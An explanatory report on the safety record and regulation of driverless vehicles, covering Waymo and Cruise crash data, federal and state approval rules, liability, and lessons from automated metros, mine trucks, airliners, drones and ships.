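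### Empty cars, freeways, snow and drunk drivers

A driverless taxi often has nobody inside who could be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed. Only property was damaged in 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Jang studied several companies and found that someone was hurt in 28% of crashes of driverless cars and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

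Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Its 82% reduction in airbag crashes is strong evidence that the cars have fewer severe collisions. Jang's figures suggest that if every crash were as likely to hurt someone as a crash with passengers aboard, Waymo's injury rate would rise by about 56%, from 0.67 to 1.04 per million miles. That would still be 72% below the human benchmark of 3.77. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may use different streets at different times from trips without them.

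Society as a whole benefits when fewer people are at risk, but Teoh and colleagues say that extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

The lack of freeway data is a more serious gap. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the IIHS study ended before its driverless cars used freeways. In that study's data on human drivers, 22% of crashes happened on freeways and interstates. Waymo says it will publish separate freeway results when it has driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. Until then, its record on city streets is only indirect evidence of how it performs at 65 miles an hour, when a stopped car is harder to avoid and a collision is more likely to kill.

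None of the five cities gets much snow, so the data leave winter driving untested. The comparison with human drivers is still fair, as Waymo points out, because the human data come from the same cities.

The data can't fully account for darkness either. Waymo says human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but it can't adjust for this because the traffic data are annual averages. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo. Jang also cites Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), who found automated vehicles about five times as likely as human-driven ones to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely while turning, though less likely in most other situations. Their data combined automated driving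 systems with driver-assistance features, so we can't tell how far the results apply to driverless taxis. Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections makes it doubtful that the turning result applies to Waymo.

The earlier objection that the human average includes drunk drivers applies here too. Waymo replies that comparing its service with this average shows how the service changes the current level of danger. By the earlier estimate, sober drivers' death rate is 26% to 29% below average. If the same were true of injuries, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be about 75% lower. Including drunk drivers in the average therefore explains little of the gap.

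### What federal reports reveal about other fleets

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects, and it doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive or how much of that distance they cover with a person at the wheel. Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

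Cruise's crash rate can't be calculated because its driverless mileage is missing. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported to police, nearly all in 2023, before the company stopped driverless operation that October. If Cruise had driven 32 million driverless miles, its rate would have matched Waymo's. At 10 million miles, its rate would have been about the human average, and at 5 million, twice that average.

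The descriptions of Cruise's crashes contain some warning signs. One vehicle hit another side-on in 29% of Cruise's crashes, compared with 17% of Waymo's. The researchers thought Cruise was or might have been the main contributor to 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. But Cruise operated mostly in San Francisco and Waymo mostly in Phoenix, and these percentages don't show which company crashed more often.

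In the study, Zoox had 10 crashes that people might have reported to police. All of them happened during supervised testing, so they don't show how safely its vehicles operate without drivers. Tesla's robotaxis are hard to judge for the same reason. Even with an accurate list of their crashes, calculating a crash rate would require knowing how many miles they drove with and without a supervisor aboard.

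Driverless trucks need a different comparison, because Aurora's trucks use freeways and professional truck drivers have their own crash rate. Waymo's safety on city streets is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a loaded truck at freeway speed. The American order doesn't cover Chinese companies' driving in China, so these data include neither their crashes nor their mileage there.

Comparing crash records requires both mileage and consistent rules about which crashes are reported. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) calculated that Cruise had 67 reported crashes per million test miles in California from 2015 to 2019 and Waymo had 15, while ordinary American passenger cars had about 4.4. These rates don't show how the software would have performed alone or how it compared with people, because California required the companies to report crashes that caused any amount of damage,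 and safety drivers were aboard to intervene.

The federal reports can also mislead researchers because companies record the driver type of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise entered "remote". Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 produced 456 crashes, of which 455 were Waymo's. A researcher who did this could mistake Waymo's record for that of driverless cars in general.

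Towing is an equally misleading measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated car was usually standing still when another vehicle hit it. Companies often tow a car that isn't badly damaged because it can't resume driving itself. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a severe crash, backing collisions made up about ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing collisions qualified as severe.

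NHTSA changed its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. If nobody is hurt, a company now generally has to report a crash only if it causes more than $1,000 in damage. It must still report less costly crashes if no other vehicle is involved or if its own car strikes something. This removes many trivial reports, but a small scrape still counts when the driverless car hits another vehicle but not when another vehicle hits it. Waymo therefore stopped comparing its total number of property-damage crashes with a human benchmark. The injury and airbag comparisons should be unaffected, because companies still have to report all of those crashes.

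Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report monthly mileage by location, listing supervised and driverless driving separately. They also want the reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. With those changes, anyone could calculate a basic crash rate for every American fleet without reading hundreds of descriptions.

### Dangerous driving that ends without a crash

A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so a crash rate would normally miss what the Waymo in the federal investigation mentioned earlier did. Suppose a child steps into the road during one in every 10,000 illegal passes. A fleet that illegally passed 100 stopped buses would have about a 1% chance of encountering a child in the road, and its crash record would almost certainly be the same as if it had stopped every time.

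To measure this danger directly, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed, as well as the same figures for human drivers in the same city.

Construction zones raise a similar problem on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway trips in May 2026 because of how its cars handled these zones. The pause shows that a fleet with an excellent record on city streets could still be unready for a common situation elsewhere in its operating domain. Trouble in these zones would not have affected the company's published comparison, which leaves out freeways, and pausing trips does not add to any crash count.

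Some crashes need separate study even when they are in the record. Teoh and colleagues mention an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The crash adds one to Waymo's total of more than 180 injury crashes and barely changes the rate. The investigators have to work out whether the car could have seen the child sooner, and whether it should already have been driving more slowly because children were likely to be nearby.

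## Who decides that people may be withdrawn, and who answers for a mistake?

Under American federal law, a company can largely decide for itself when its cars are ready to run without drivers, and it answers for that decision afterward. California, Britain and the countries that use type approval require permission first. Governments rewrote many of these rules in 2026, and some of the new ones have not taken effect yet.

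### Self-certification under federal law

A manufacturer can't sell a vehicle for American public roads until it certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards or obtains an exemption, according to the California Code of Regulations (tit. 13, § 228.00). The standards cover equipment such as brakes and windshield wipers, but none of them tests how well software drives. A self-driving taxi built from an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can therefore meet them all without any federal official assessing its driving.

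NHTSA started work on the first performance standards for automated driving systems in March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A federal standard must be practicable and objective, so the agency can't simply require a car to drive carefully. It is funding a three-year project to gather data for the standards, which suggests they are still some way off.

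Vehicles without driver controls get closer attention because some older equipment standards assume a driver is present. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced an exemption that lets Zoox put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. One legal ground for such an exemption is overall safety "at least equal to the overall safety level of nonexempt vehicles". NHTSA now attaches operating conditions that it can loosen or tighten as the technology changes.

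NHTSA therefore has more say over Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, than over a company whose driverless cars have one. But the agency is also rewriting the old standards, and it expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions. If it finishes the rewrite before the performance standards are ready, it could lose the control that exemptions give it.

### Approval in California, Britain and Europe

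California also requires its own permits. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must use its testing to satisfy the department that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". A company would support that claim with its test record and a safety case, but the rule sets no maximum crash rate.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether a vehicle may drive itself. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intended one of its features to drive autonomously and the vehicle can do so safely and legally, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government must also write safety principles under which authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as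 "careful and competent human drivers" and their use should make British roads safer overall. Courts already judge human drivers by the "careful and competent" standard.

A car could meet the second aim and miss the first. By the earlier estimate for sober drivers, one only 20% safer than average might reduce deaths and still drive worse than a careful person, so a good record against average drivers would not be enough. The draft principles cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Tests against a model of an attentive driver, like the one Waymo built, would give more direct evidence of how well a car handles hazards.

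The British standard is not yet in use. The government published the draft in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). It plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association.

European countries use type approval, in which a national authority examines each vehicle model before its maker can sell it. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Makers must use a safety case and a safety management system to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They must also combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and continue monitoring after launch, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in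 *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours, although makers may use another measure. At 30 miles an hour, that is about a third of the American road death rate. By the zero-failure rule, proving that a vehicle meets the target would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at 20 miles an hour. No maker can drive that far before its first approval, so approval has to depend mostly on the safety case.

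The UN rules come in two versions, one for countries that use type approval and one for countries that use self-certification, which can adopt it through their own lawmaking. NHTSA reports that the United States voted in favor, but the vote did not change American law. The type-approval version had not taken effect by October 2026, because countries have six months to object.

| Route | What the company must show | Who decides, and when | Standard of safety | Status in October 2026 |
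|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The vehicle meets equipment standards | The company, before sale; NHTSA can seek a recall later | No standard for driving itself | In force; driving standards under development |
| California | Test miles, a safety case and, for driverless cars, a remote link | The DMV, before each stage | No "unreasonable risk" | In force |
| Britain | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | The transport secretary, before use | At least that of "careful and competent" drivers | Act passed; principles in draft |
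| European and UN type approval | A safety case, a safety management system and several kinds of test | A national authority, before sale | No unreasonable risk | EU rules in force; UN rules adopted but not yet in effect |

### One application through California's stages

Suppose a new company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in Sacramento. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to first test its cars in controlled conditions that resemble the streets where it plans to drive. It then applies for a permit to test with drivers, shows that it can pay $5 million in damages, and describes its safety case. Its test drivers must have a nearly clean record, with no drunk driving conviction in the past ten years, and must be trained to recover from dangerous situations. Members of the public may ride, but the company can't charge them.

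After 50,000 miles, the company can apply to test without drivers. It must certify that its cars meet the definition of Level 4 or 5 and have a communication link to remote staff, with a backup network. It must also explain what a car will do if the link fails, and give police and firefighters instructions for approaching, disabling and moving a car.

After another 50,000 miles, this time with nobody in the driver's seat, the company can apply for a deployment permit. The application lists the past year's crashes, hard braking and cars that got stuck in traffic lanes. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. Even with a deployment permit, the company can't sell robotaxi rides without separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The 2026 rules did not change that requirement, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty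 deployment* (2026).

The deployment permit covers only the service the company described. To add another city, the company needs an amended permit and at least 25,000 more test miles. It also needs approval to use a new type of road, change its hours, add a different car model or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Installing new driving software is not on this list, although a major update can make the old test miles much weaker evidence.

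### What the rules require of remote staff

California distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. An assistant needs a driver's license and must be trained and certified for each type of request. The rule doesn't specify which country must issue the license, which matters for companies like Waymo that have assistants in the Philippines. A remote driver also needs a state permit and a driving record that meets the standard for test drivers.

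The state does not set a minimum number of assistants, but a company has to describe how it decides how many it needs. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. This is a large change from the 2025 power cut, when dispatchers struggled to reach Waymo. The two-minute limit covers only sending the order, though, and a stuck car may take much longer to leave.

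China's transport ministry, by contrast, issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that call for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, a fleet of Waymo's size would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. That many people could have answered every request in the hypothetical power cut described earlier, but most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but it doesn't let a company reduce its staff when it makes its cars need less help.

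Germany's 2021 law requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch off its driving system remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously.

### How Cruise lost its permits

The hardest test of California's staged approval was the Cruise incident described earlier. On October 2, 2023, the robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over instead of staying where it was.

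Cruise had permission to operate the car without a driver. Less than eight weeks earlier, the Public Utilities Commission had allowed it to charge for rides across San Francisco at all hours. In August, after a collision with a fire truck, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet. That meant fewer cars could cause harm, but the undiscovered fault remained.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the day after the crash and played them a video. According to the DMV's suspension order, the footage officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The department learned this from another agency and received the rest of the footage on October 13. Cruise said that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.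 More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials, yet the staff who played the video did not point it out.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, citing misrepresentation and danger to the public. Cruise could still test its cars, but only with safety drivers. The company soon stopped driverless operation nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

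The 2026 rules still let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. The DMV can also take milder steps, such as restricting a fleet's size, area or hours, or requiring a person in each car. But the data recorder required in every car has to save only the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterward. The DMV can request more footage, but in 2023 it learned that more existed only from someone else.

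### How responsibility moves from driver to company

During supervised testing, the operator can still take most of the blame. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had found that Uber's own decisions contributed to the crash.

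When a driverless car causes an injury or breaks a traffic law, there is no driver in the car to blame. California requires the company to show that it can pay for injuries its cars cause. Since July 2026, police who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The rules attach no fine to the notice, but the DMV may respond with measures ranging from a request for data to restrictions on the fleet.

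Cruise paid three penalties for giving incomplete, misleading or false accounts of the crash in which its car dragged a woman: $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case. None of them was for the dragging itself, which Cruise had to settle with the injured woman. British law also treats honesty as a separate duty and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

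Remote staff complicate this division. If the software follows an assistant's bad advice and someone is hurt, the injured person has an obvious party to sue when one company both employs the assistant and runs the software. Whom to sue is less obvious when a contractor supplies the assistants or one company's software drives another company's cars.

### When a private owner has to take over

Responsibility for a crash can be unclear in a private Level 3 car, because it may pass from the company to the owner within seconds. Suppose a car traveling at 60 miles an hour requests a takeover ten seconds before it reaches a closed lane. The owner takes the wheel after eight seconds, swerves too hard and hits another car. The manufacturer can say that the owner was driving when the car crashed, and the owner can reply that the car left too little time. The takeover studies described earlier make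 both arguments plausible.

In California, an owner must accept an agreement certifying that they understand the system's abilities and limits before first using it. The agreement may help a manufacturer in court, but it doesn't show that someone can take over safely after twenty minutes of reading email.

Victims have some protection because the manufacturer must be able to pay damages and the owner must still carry insurance. The saved data may also show when the car asked for help. It is unclear how a court would divide the blame. The nearest American example involves Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a 2019 death in which the driver, while using Autopilot, had been reaching for a dropped phone. Juries may therefore blame a manufacturer even when the driver had a duty to watch the road. At Level 3 the driver is allowed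 to look away, so the manufacturer's share could well be larger.

Britain's 2024 Act assigns responsibility more clearly. A person in the driver's seat will not be guilty of an offense for the way an authorized car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, this protection lasts until a set transition period ends. An older law makes the insurer pay victims first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, which should spare an injured cyclist a long argument about software. But the older law had had no practical effect by June 2026, because Britain had not listed any vehicle as automated under it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

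### Approval first, or recall afterward?

The main argument for requiring approval before launch is that a recall usually comes after someone has been hurt or put in danger. Requiring approval also forces a company to prepare for duties that a crash rate doesn't measure, such as answering the fire department. Critics reply that no test before launch is long enough to reveal rare faults, so regulators may delay a useful service without learning much.

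The critics are right that California's 100,000 test miles are too few to reveal rare faults. If a fault causes one serious injury every 10 million miles, the test miles have about a 1% chance of exposing it through such an injury. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have one every two and a half weeks on average. Monitoring would take much longer to reveal the fault at a small company. The 100 taxis in Sacramento would average one such injury about every year and a half if each drove as much as a Waymo car.

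California's approval process did not catch the fault in Cruise's software or prepare Waymo for the 2025 power cut. Regulators have found more problems by monitoring vehicles after launch. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls, involving both driverless and driver-assistance systems. Before NHTSA ordered companies to report these crashes, it often learned of them from the news or the police.

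A recall may not fix the problem. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, but Austin's school district reported more illegal passes afterward. Under American law, Waymo did not have to prove to a regulator that the fix worked before the cars returned to the road. Regulators also depend on companies to report honestly. In the Cruise case, officials had trouble learning that a car had dragged a pedestrian, even though its cameras had recorded it.

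Approval works best for things a regulator can check in advance, such as whether a car stops safely when its link fails or whether staff answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. Rare driving mistakes will mostly appear after launch, so it makes sense to start with a small fleet and require new evidence before it grows. NHTSA's adjustable conditions for Zoox and California's powers to limit a fleet both allow this. But California's rules don't automatically require a new permit when a company goes from 100 cars to 3,000 in the same area, even though the larger fleet could block far more streets in a single power cut.

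## Have other machines lost their operators, and does the human ever leave entirely?

Elevators lost their operators decades ago. In the early twentieth century, an operator in a large building closed the doors, worked a lever and tried to stop the car level with the floor. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time, with push buttons, automatic leveling and locks that keep the car from moving while a door is open. By the 1970s operators were rare. An elevator moves along one line in a closed shaft, and if a fault develops, its brakes can stop it and hold it in place without human help. People still inspect elevators, repair them and free trapped passengers. The American safety code, ASME A17.1, requires a two-way link between the car and someone who can send help, which is a simple form of remote assistance.

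### Driverless metros

Metros have come closest to repeating this with a vehicle. Railways grade their trains by how they divide the work between staff and machines. At grade 0 a person drives by sight, as on a tram. Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine* explains that at grade 1 a driver controls the train, but a protection system brakes it if it goes too fast or passes a red signal. At grade 2 the train speeds up and brakes by itself, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and starts the train at each departure. Grade 3 replaces the driver with an attendant on board, and grade 4 trains run with no staff aboard. Unlike the driving levels for cars, these grades also cover who handles an emergency.

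Tunnels, fences and platform doors leave a grade 4 train with much less to deal with than a driverless taxi. The signaling system tracks every train and keeps other trains out of a stretch of line ahead of it. If a train loses contact with the system, it brakes. The platform doors open only when a train has stopped in line with them, so nobody can fall in front of a train. Vancouver and Nuremberg have run unattended trains without platform doors, using sensors that stop a train if someone is on the track.

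Grade 4 metros are more than 40 years old. According to *Automated metros*, an overview by UITP, the international public transport association, the number of grade 4 lines grew from 62 in 2017 to 80 in 2020, when 48 cities had at least one. Railway Pro's *Study* reports that RATP Dev, a French operator, has since counted more than 2,300 km (about 1,400 miles) of these lines. Yet Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* puts grade 4 at only 9% of the world's metro length in 2023. Designing a new line without drivers is fairly easy, but converting an old one means changing trains, signals and platforms while passengers are still using them. Paris and Nuremberg have converted lines, and Madrid is working on converting its Line 6.

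UITP describes these metros as safe but publishes no accident rate in its overview, so we can't compare them with driven lines the way researchers have compared Waymo with human drivers. These metros have had serious accidents. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the command to reverse from reaching a train's motors. The train left the terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a staff member driving an empty train by hand after a fault went the wrong way and collided with an automated train full of passengers, injuring more than 200 people. The signaling that keeps trains apart gives much less protection once a person takes over a broken train.

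A train can still be dangerous after it stops. Passengers stuck in a tunnel may force the doors and walk along the track, possibly next to a live rail. UITP has published on this "spontaneous evacuation" from unattended trains. Someone has to talk to the passengers, hold other trains back and send staff, which is why a driverless metro still has a control room.

### Haul trucks in mines

Driverless trucks carry ore and waste around open-pit mines, on private roads where the mine decides who may enter. A control room assigns each truck a route, and the system reserves the road just ahead of it. Bulldozers, water carts and pickup trucks broadcast their positions and have screens that show where the driverless trucks are about to go. If one of these vehicles enters a driverless truck's reserved path, the driverless truck brakes. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining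 Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 trucks in July 2026 that were running autonomously or equipped to do so. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) gave a count of 3,832 a year earlier. China accounted for about 95% of the increase.

A mine can't fence off every danger, because people work there too. WorkSafe WA's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the state's code of practice, warns that combining driverless and staffed operations can create risks that conventional mining doesn't have. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, looked at 53 incidents that mines in the state reported between 2010 and 2021. In the most common type, which accounted for 18 incidents, a vehicle with a human driver strayed into a driverless truck's path. Seven of those ended in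 a collision. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, one began when a control-room operator sent a truck around a loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way didn't know the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km an hour (25 miles an hour) it couldn't stop in time.

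In another ten incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads, often after a water cart had sprayed the surface to keep dust down. A human driver might have noticed the wet road and slowed down. The control-room operator can't see the road surface and relies on people in the pit to report its condition.

A safe stop can turn dangerous even when every part of the system works as intended. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes two trucks that halted as designed after a communications trailer failed. Two workers went to recover them. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues explain that the workers' own vehicles had been projecting a protective zone around themselves, which kept the trucks stopped. When the workers switched that equipment off, the trucks resumed their jobs. One moved as a worker climbed into the cab, and the other moved as the second worker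 was about to board.

We can't calculate a rate from the 53 incidents because we don't know how many hours the trucks drove. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) gives rates for one Western Australian mine over five financial years. Driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours and manually driven ones 968, a difference of about 11%. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a fall of more than 90% in the mine's overall incident rate over four years. That fall could partly reflect other improvements at the mine, so the direct comparison is the better guide to what the driverless trucks changed. But the comparison counts incidents of every severity, and it doesn't capture the simplest benefit, which is that there was nobody in either cab to be hurt when two driverless trucks slid into each other in the rain.

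Some of the drivers' work has moved to the control room. One controller told researchers that each controller looked after about 25 trucks on average and also planned the trucks' work. Several controllers had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but found that it made them harder. Some went six hours without a break, even to use the toilet, because nobody could cover for them. The mines have trouble recruiting and keeping controllers, which adds to the workload of those who stay.

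### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airliners have landed themselves with paying passengers aboard since 1965. If the wind is within limits, the pilots agree the approach with air traffic control and set up the autopilot, which usually follows radio signals to a suitably equipped runway. The pilots monitor the descent and climb away if something looks wrong. Airbus has gone further with an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself, but FLYER, an aviation magazine, shows both pilots' hands hovering over the controls.

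The harder problem is a failure far from a runway. A taxi can pull over, but an airliner has to land, which may take hours. Until then, someone has to deal with the fault, choose an airport, talk to controllers and keep flying the airplane.

European rules require at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of two alternatives. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly the whole trip. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports experiments on how the first arrangement affects workload, awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and after failures. In June 2025, the agency concluded that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that even the cruise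 arrangement was as safe, with today's cockpits, as two pilots flying together (AIN, *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, 2025).

EASA lists five open problems with letting one pilot fly while the other rests. The pilot flying alone may become drowsy or fall ill without anyone noticing, and nobody checks their decisions. The resting pilot may be groggy when an alarm wakes them, which is a worse form of the takeover problem car drivers face. The cockpit is also left empty when the lone pilot uses the toilet.

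A rough calculation shows how much the second pilot contributes to one of these. Suppose a pilot has a 1% chance in any year of suddenly becoming unable to fly, spread evenly over the year's 8,760 hours, or one chance in 876,000 per hour. If every incapacitation in a single-pilot airliner caused a crash, the rate would be about 1,100 times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. With two pilots, both would be incapacitated in the same hour only about once in 770 billion hours if the causes were independent, though smoke or bad food could affect both. To replace the second pilot in this role, an automatic system would have to save the flight in all but about one in 1,100 cases.

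That is achievable. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,400 such landings without a failure would show it, and since 2020 some small airplanes have had an emergency system that chooses an airport and lands if the pilot can't. But test landings may not reproduce the weather, traffic and damaged equipment of a real emergency, and something would still have to replace the two pilots' cross-checking of each other. EASA plans to develop better cockpit technology with two pilots still aboard and consider smaller crews only if the technology proves its value there. Its study shows that nobody yet has the evidence to remove the second pilot, though it doesn't show that flying with one is unsafe.

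### Drones and ships

Most commercial drones in the United States must stay within sight of their pilot or a chain of observers unless the operator gets an individual waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A proposed rule known as Part 108 would make flights beyond that range routine, at altitudes up to 400 feet. Operators of larger or riskier fleets would need a flight coordinator to oversee the drones and intervene if necessary, and an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, and the agency would decide case by case whether an operator could fly several drones at once. The government missed a February 1, 2026, deadline amid a dispute over when drones and crewed aircraft must give way to each other, according to DroneXL (2026). The final rule was still under federal review on December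 3, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The evidence includes a trial program with more than 48,000 flights beyond sight, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*. Even if no drone in the program had hit another aircraft, that would only support a claim that collisions happen less than once in 16,000 flights.

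Uncrewed ships are at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says the code took effect in July as a voluntary standard, that a mandatory version should follow in 2032, and that few ships yet run without a crew. A ship that can't continue normally is supposed to enter a planned "fallback state" that avoids harm to people and other vessels. That may be hard, because a ship without power drifts and can anchor only in shallow enough water. The text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), calls for a human master, who may be ashore, to be responsible for each ship. It also says that the people managing the ship should "always be able and prepared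 to take over" from its autonomous functions. Bainbridge's findings about people who watch reliable machines suggest that this will be difficult on an uneventful ocean crossing.

### What the machines without operators have in common

| Machine | How open is its environment? | Is stopping safe? | Where its people now work | Evidence behind the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Closed shaft | Yes, though passengers may be trapped | Inspection, repair and emergency lines | Brakes and door locks that engineers can test; decades of use |
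| Driverless metro | Closed track, often with platform doors | Usually; passengers leaving the train are a risk | Control rooms, stations and depots | Tests of signaling; over 40 years of service |
| Mine truck | Private site shared with trained drivers | Usually; wet roads and recovery are risks | Control rooms and other vehicles in the pit | Mine safety plans; incident records |
| Driverless taxi | Public streets in a limited domain | Usually, but it depends where | Remote assistance centers, depots and field crews | Test driving, simulation and safety cases; then crash records |
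| Drone beyond sight | Low airspace shared with other aircraft | Often, if it can land clear of people | On the ground, watching or ready to intervene | Trial flights under waivers; US rule pending |
| Cargo ship | Open sea and busy ports | Sometimes; it may drift | Mostly still aboard | Sea trials; voluntary code |
| Airliner | Shared airspace in most weather | No, it has to land first | Two pilots in the cockpit | Not enough yet to remove either pilot |

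Elevators and metros owe much of their success to running in closed environments. Engineers can list most of what might go wrong there and test the response to each problem, so they don't need hundreds of millions of miles to learn how strangers behave. Having a single owner also helps. A metro operator can rebuild its platforms, and a mine can require a transmitter in every pickup truck, but a taxi company can't rebuild the streets of Phoenix or require transmitters in the other vehicles on them.

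A closed environment is not essential. Waymo's taxis share open streets with people who have no training and carry no transmitter, and they still injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But they can usually stop when in doubt. No machine in the table has lost its operator on a large scale without a fairly safe way to stop, so being able to stop safely looks more important than closed surroundings.

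In every case, people have moved to other jobs around the machine, and those jobs carry some of the remaining danger. The Kuala Lumpur crash happened during recovery from a fault, and so did the two cases of a truck moving as workers boarded it. A company that withdraws its operators needs a safe procedure for sending people back in.

### Does human judgment always temper autonomy?

David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, thinks full autonomy is the wrong goal. He told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* contains 30 to 40 examples of autonomous systems, and that human judgment and experience tempered the autonomy in every one. He draws on spacecraft, undersea vehicles, airliners and military drones. The Soviet Union's spacecraft were more automated than NASA's, he says, mainly because their computers were less advanced. Apollo's digital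 computers allowed engineers to give the astronauts a more flexible role. He wants researchers to aim for a "perfect five" on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is full autonomy and five lets people turn automation up or down as needed.

He argues that designers of a fully autonomous machine must completely understand the task and its surroundings before the trip begins. People on the spot notice things the designers didn't foresee, and they make many small corrections that never appear in accident statistics because nothing goes wrong. Research on mine trucks supports his argument. Pascoe and colleagues found that the most common hazard with manual trucks was the driver's lack of awareness, while with driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. Automation removed the first hazard but exposed road problems that drivers had been handling.

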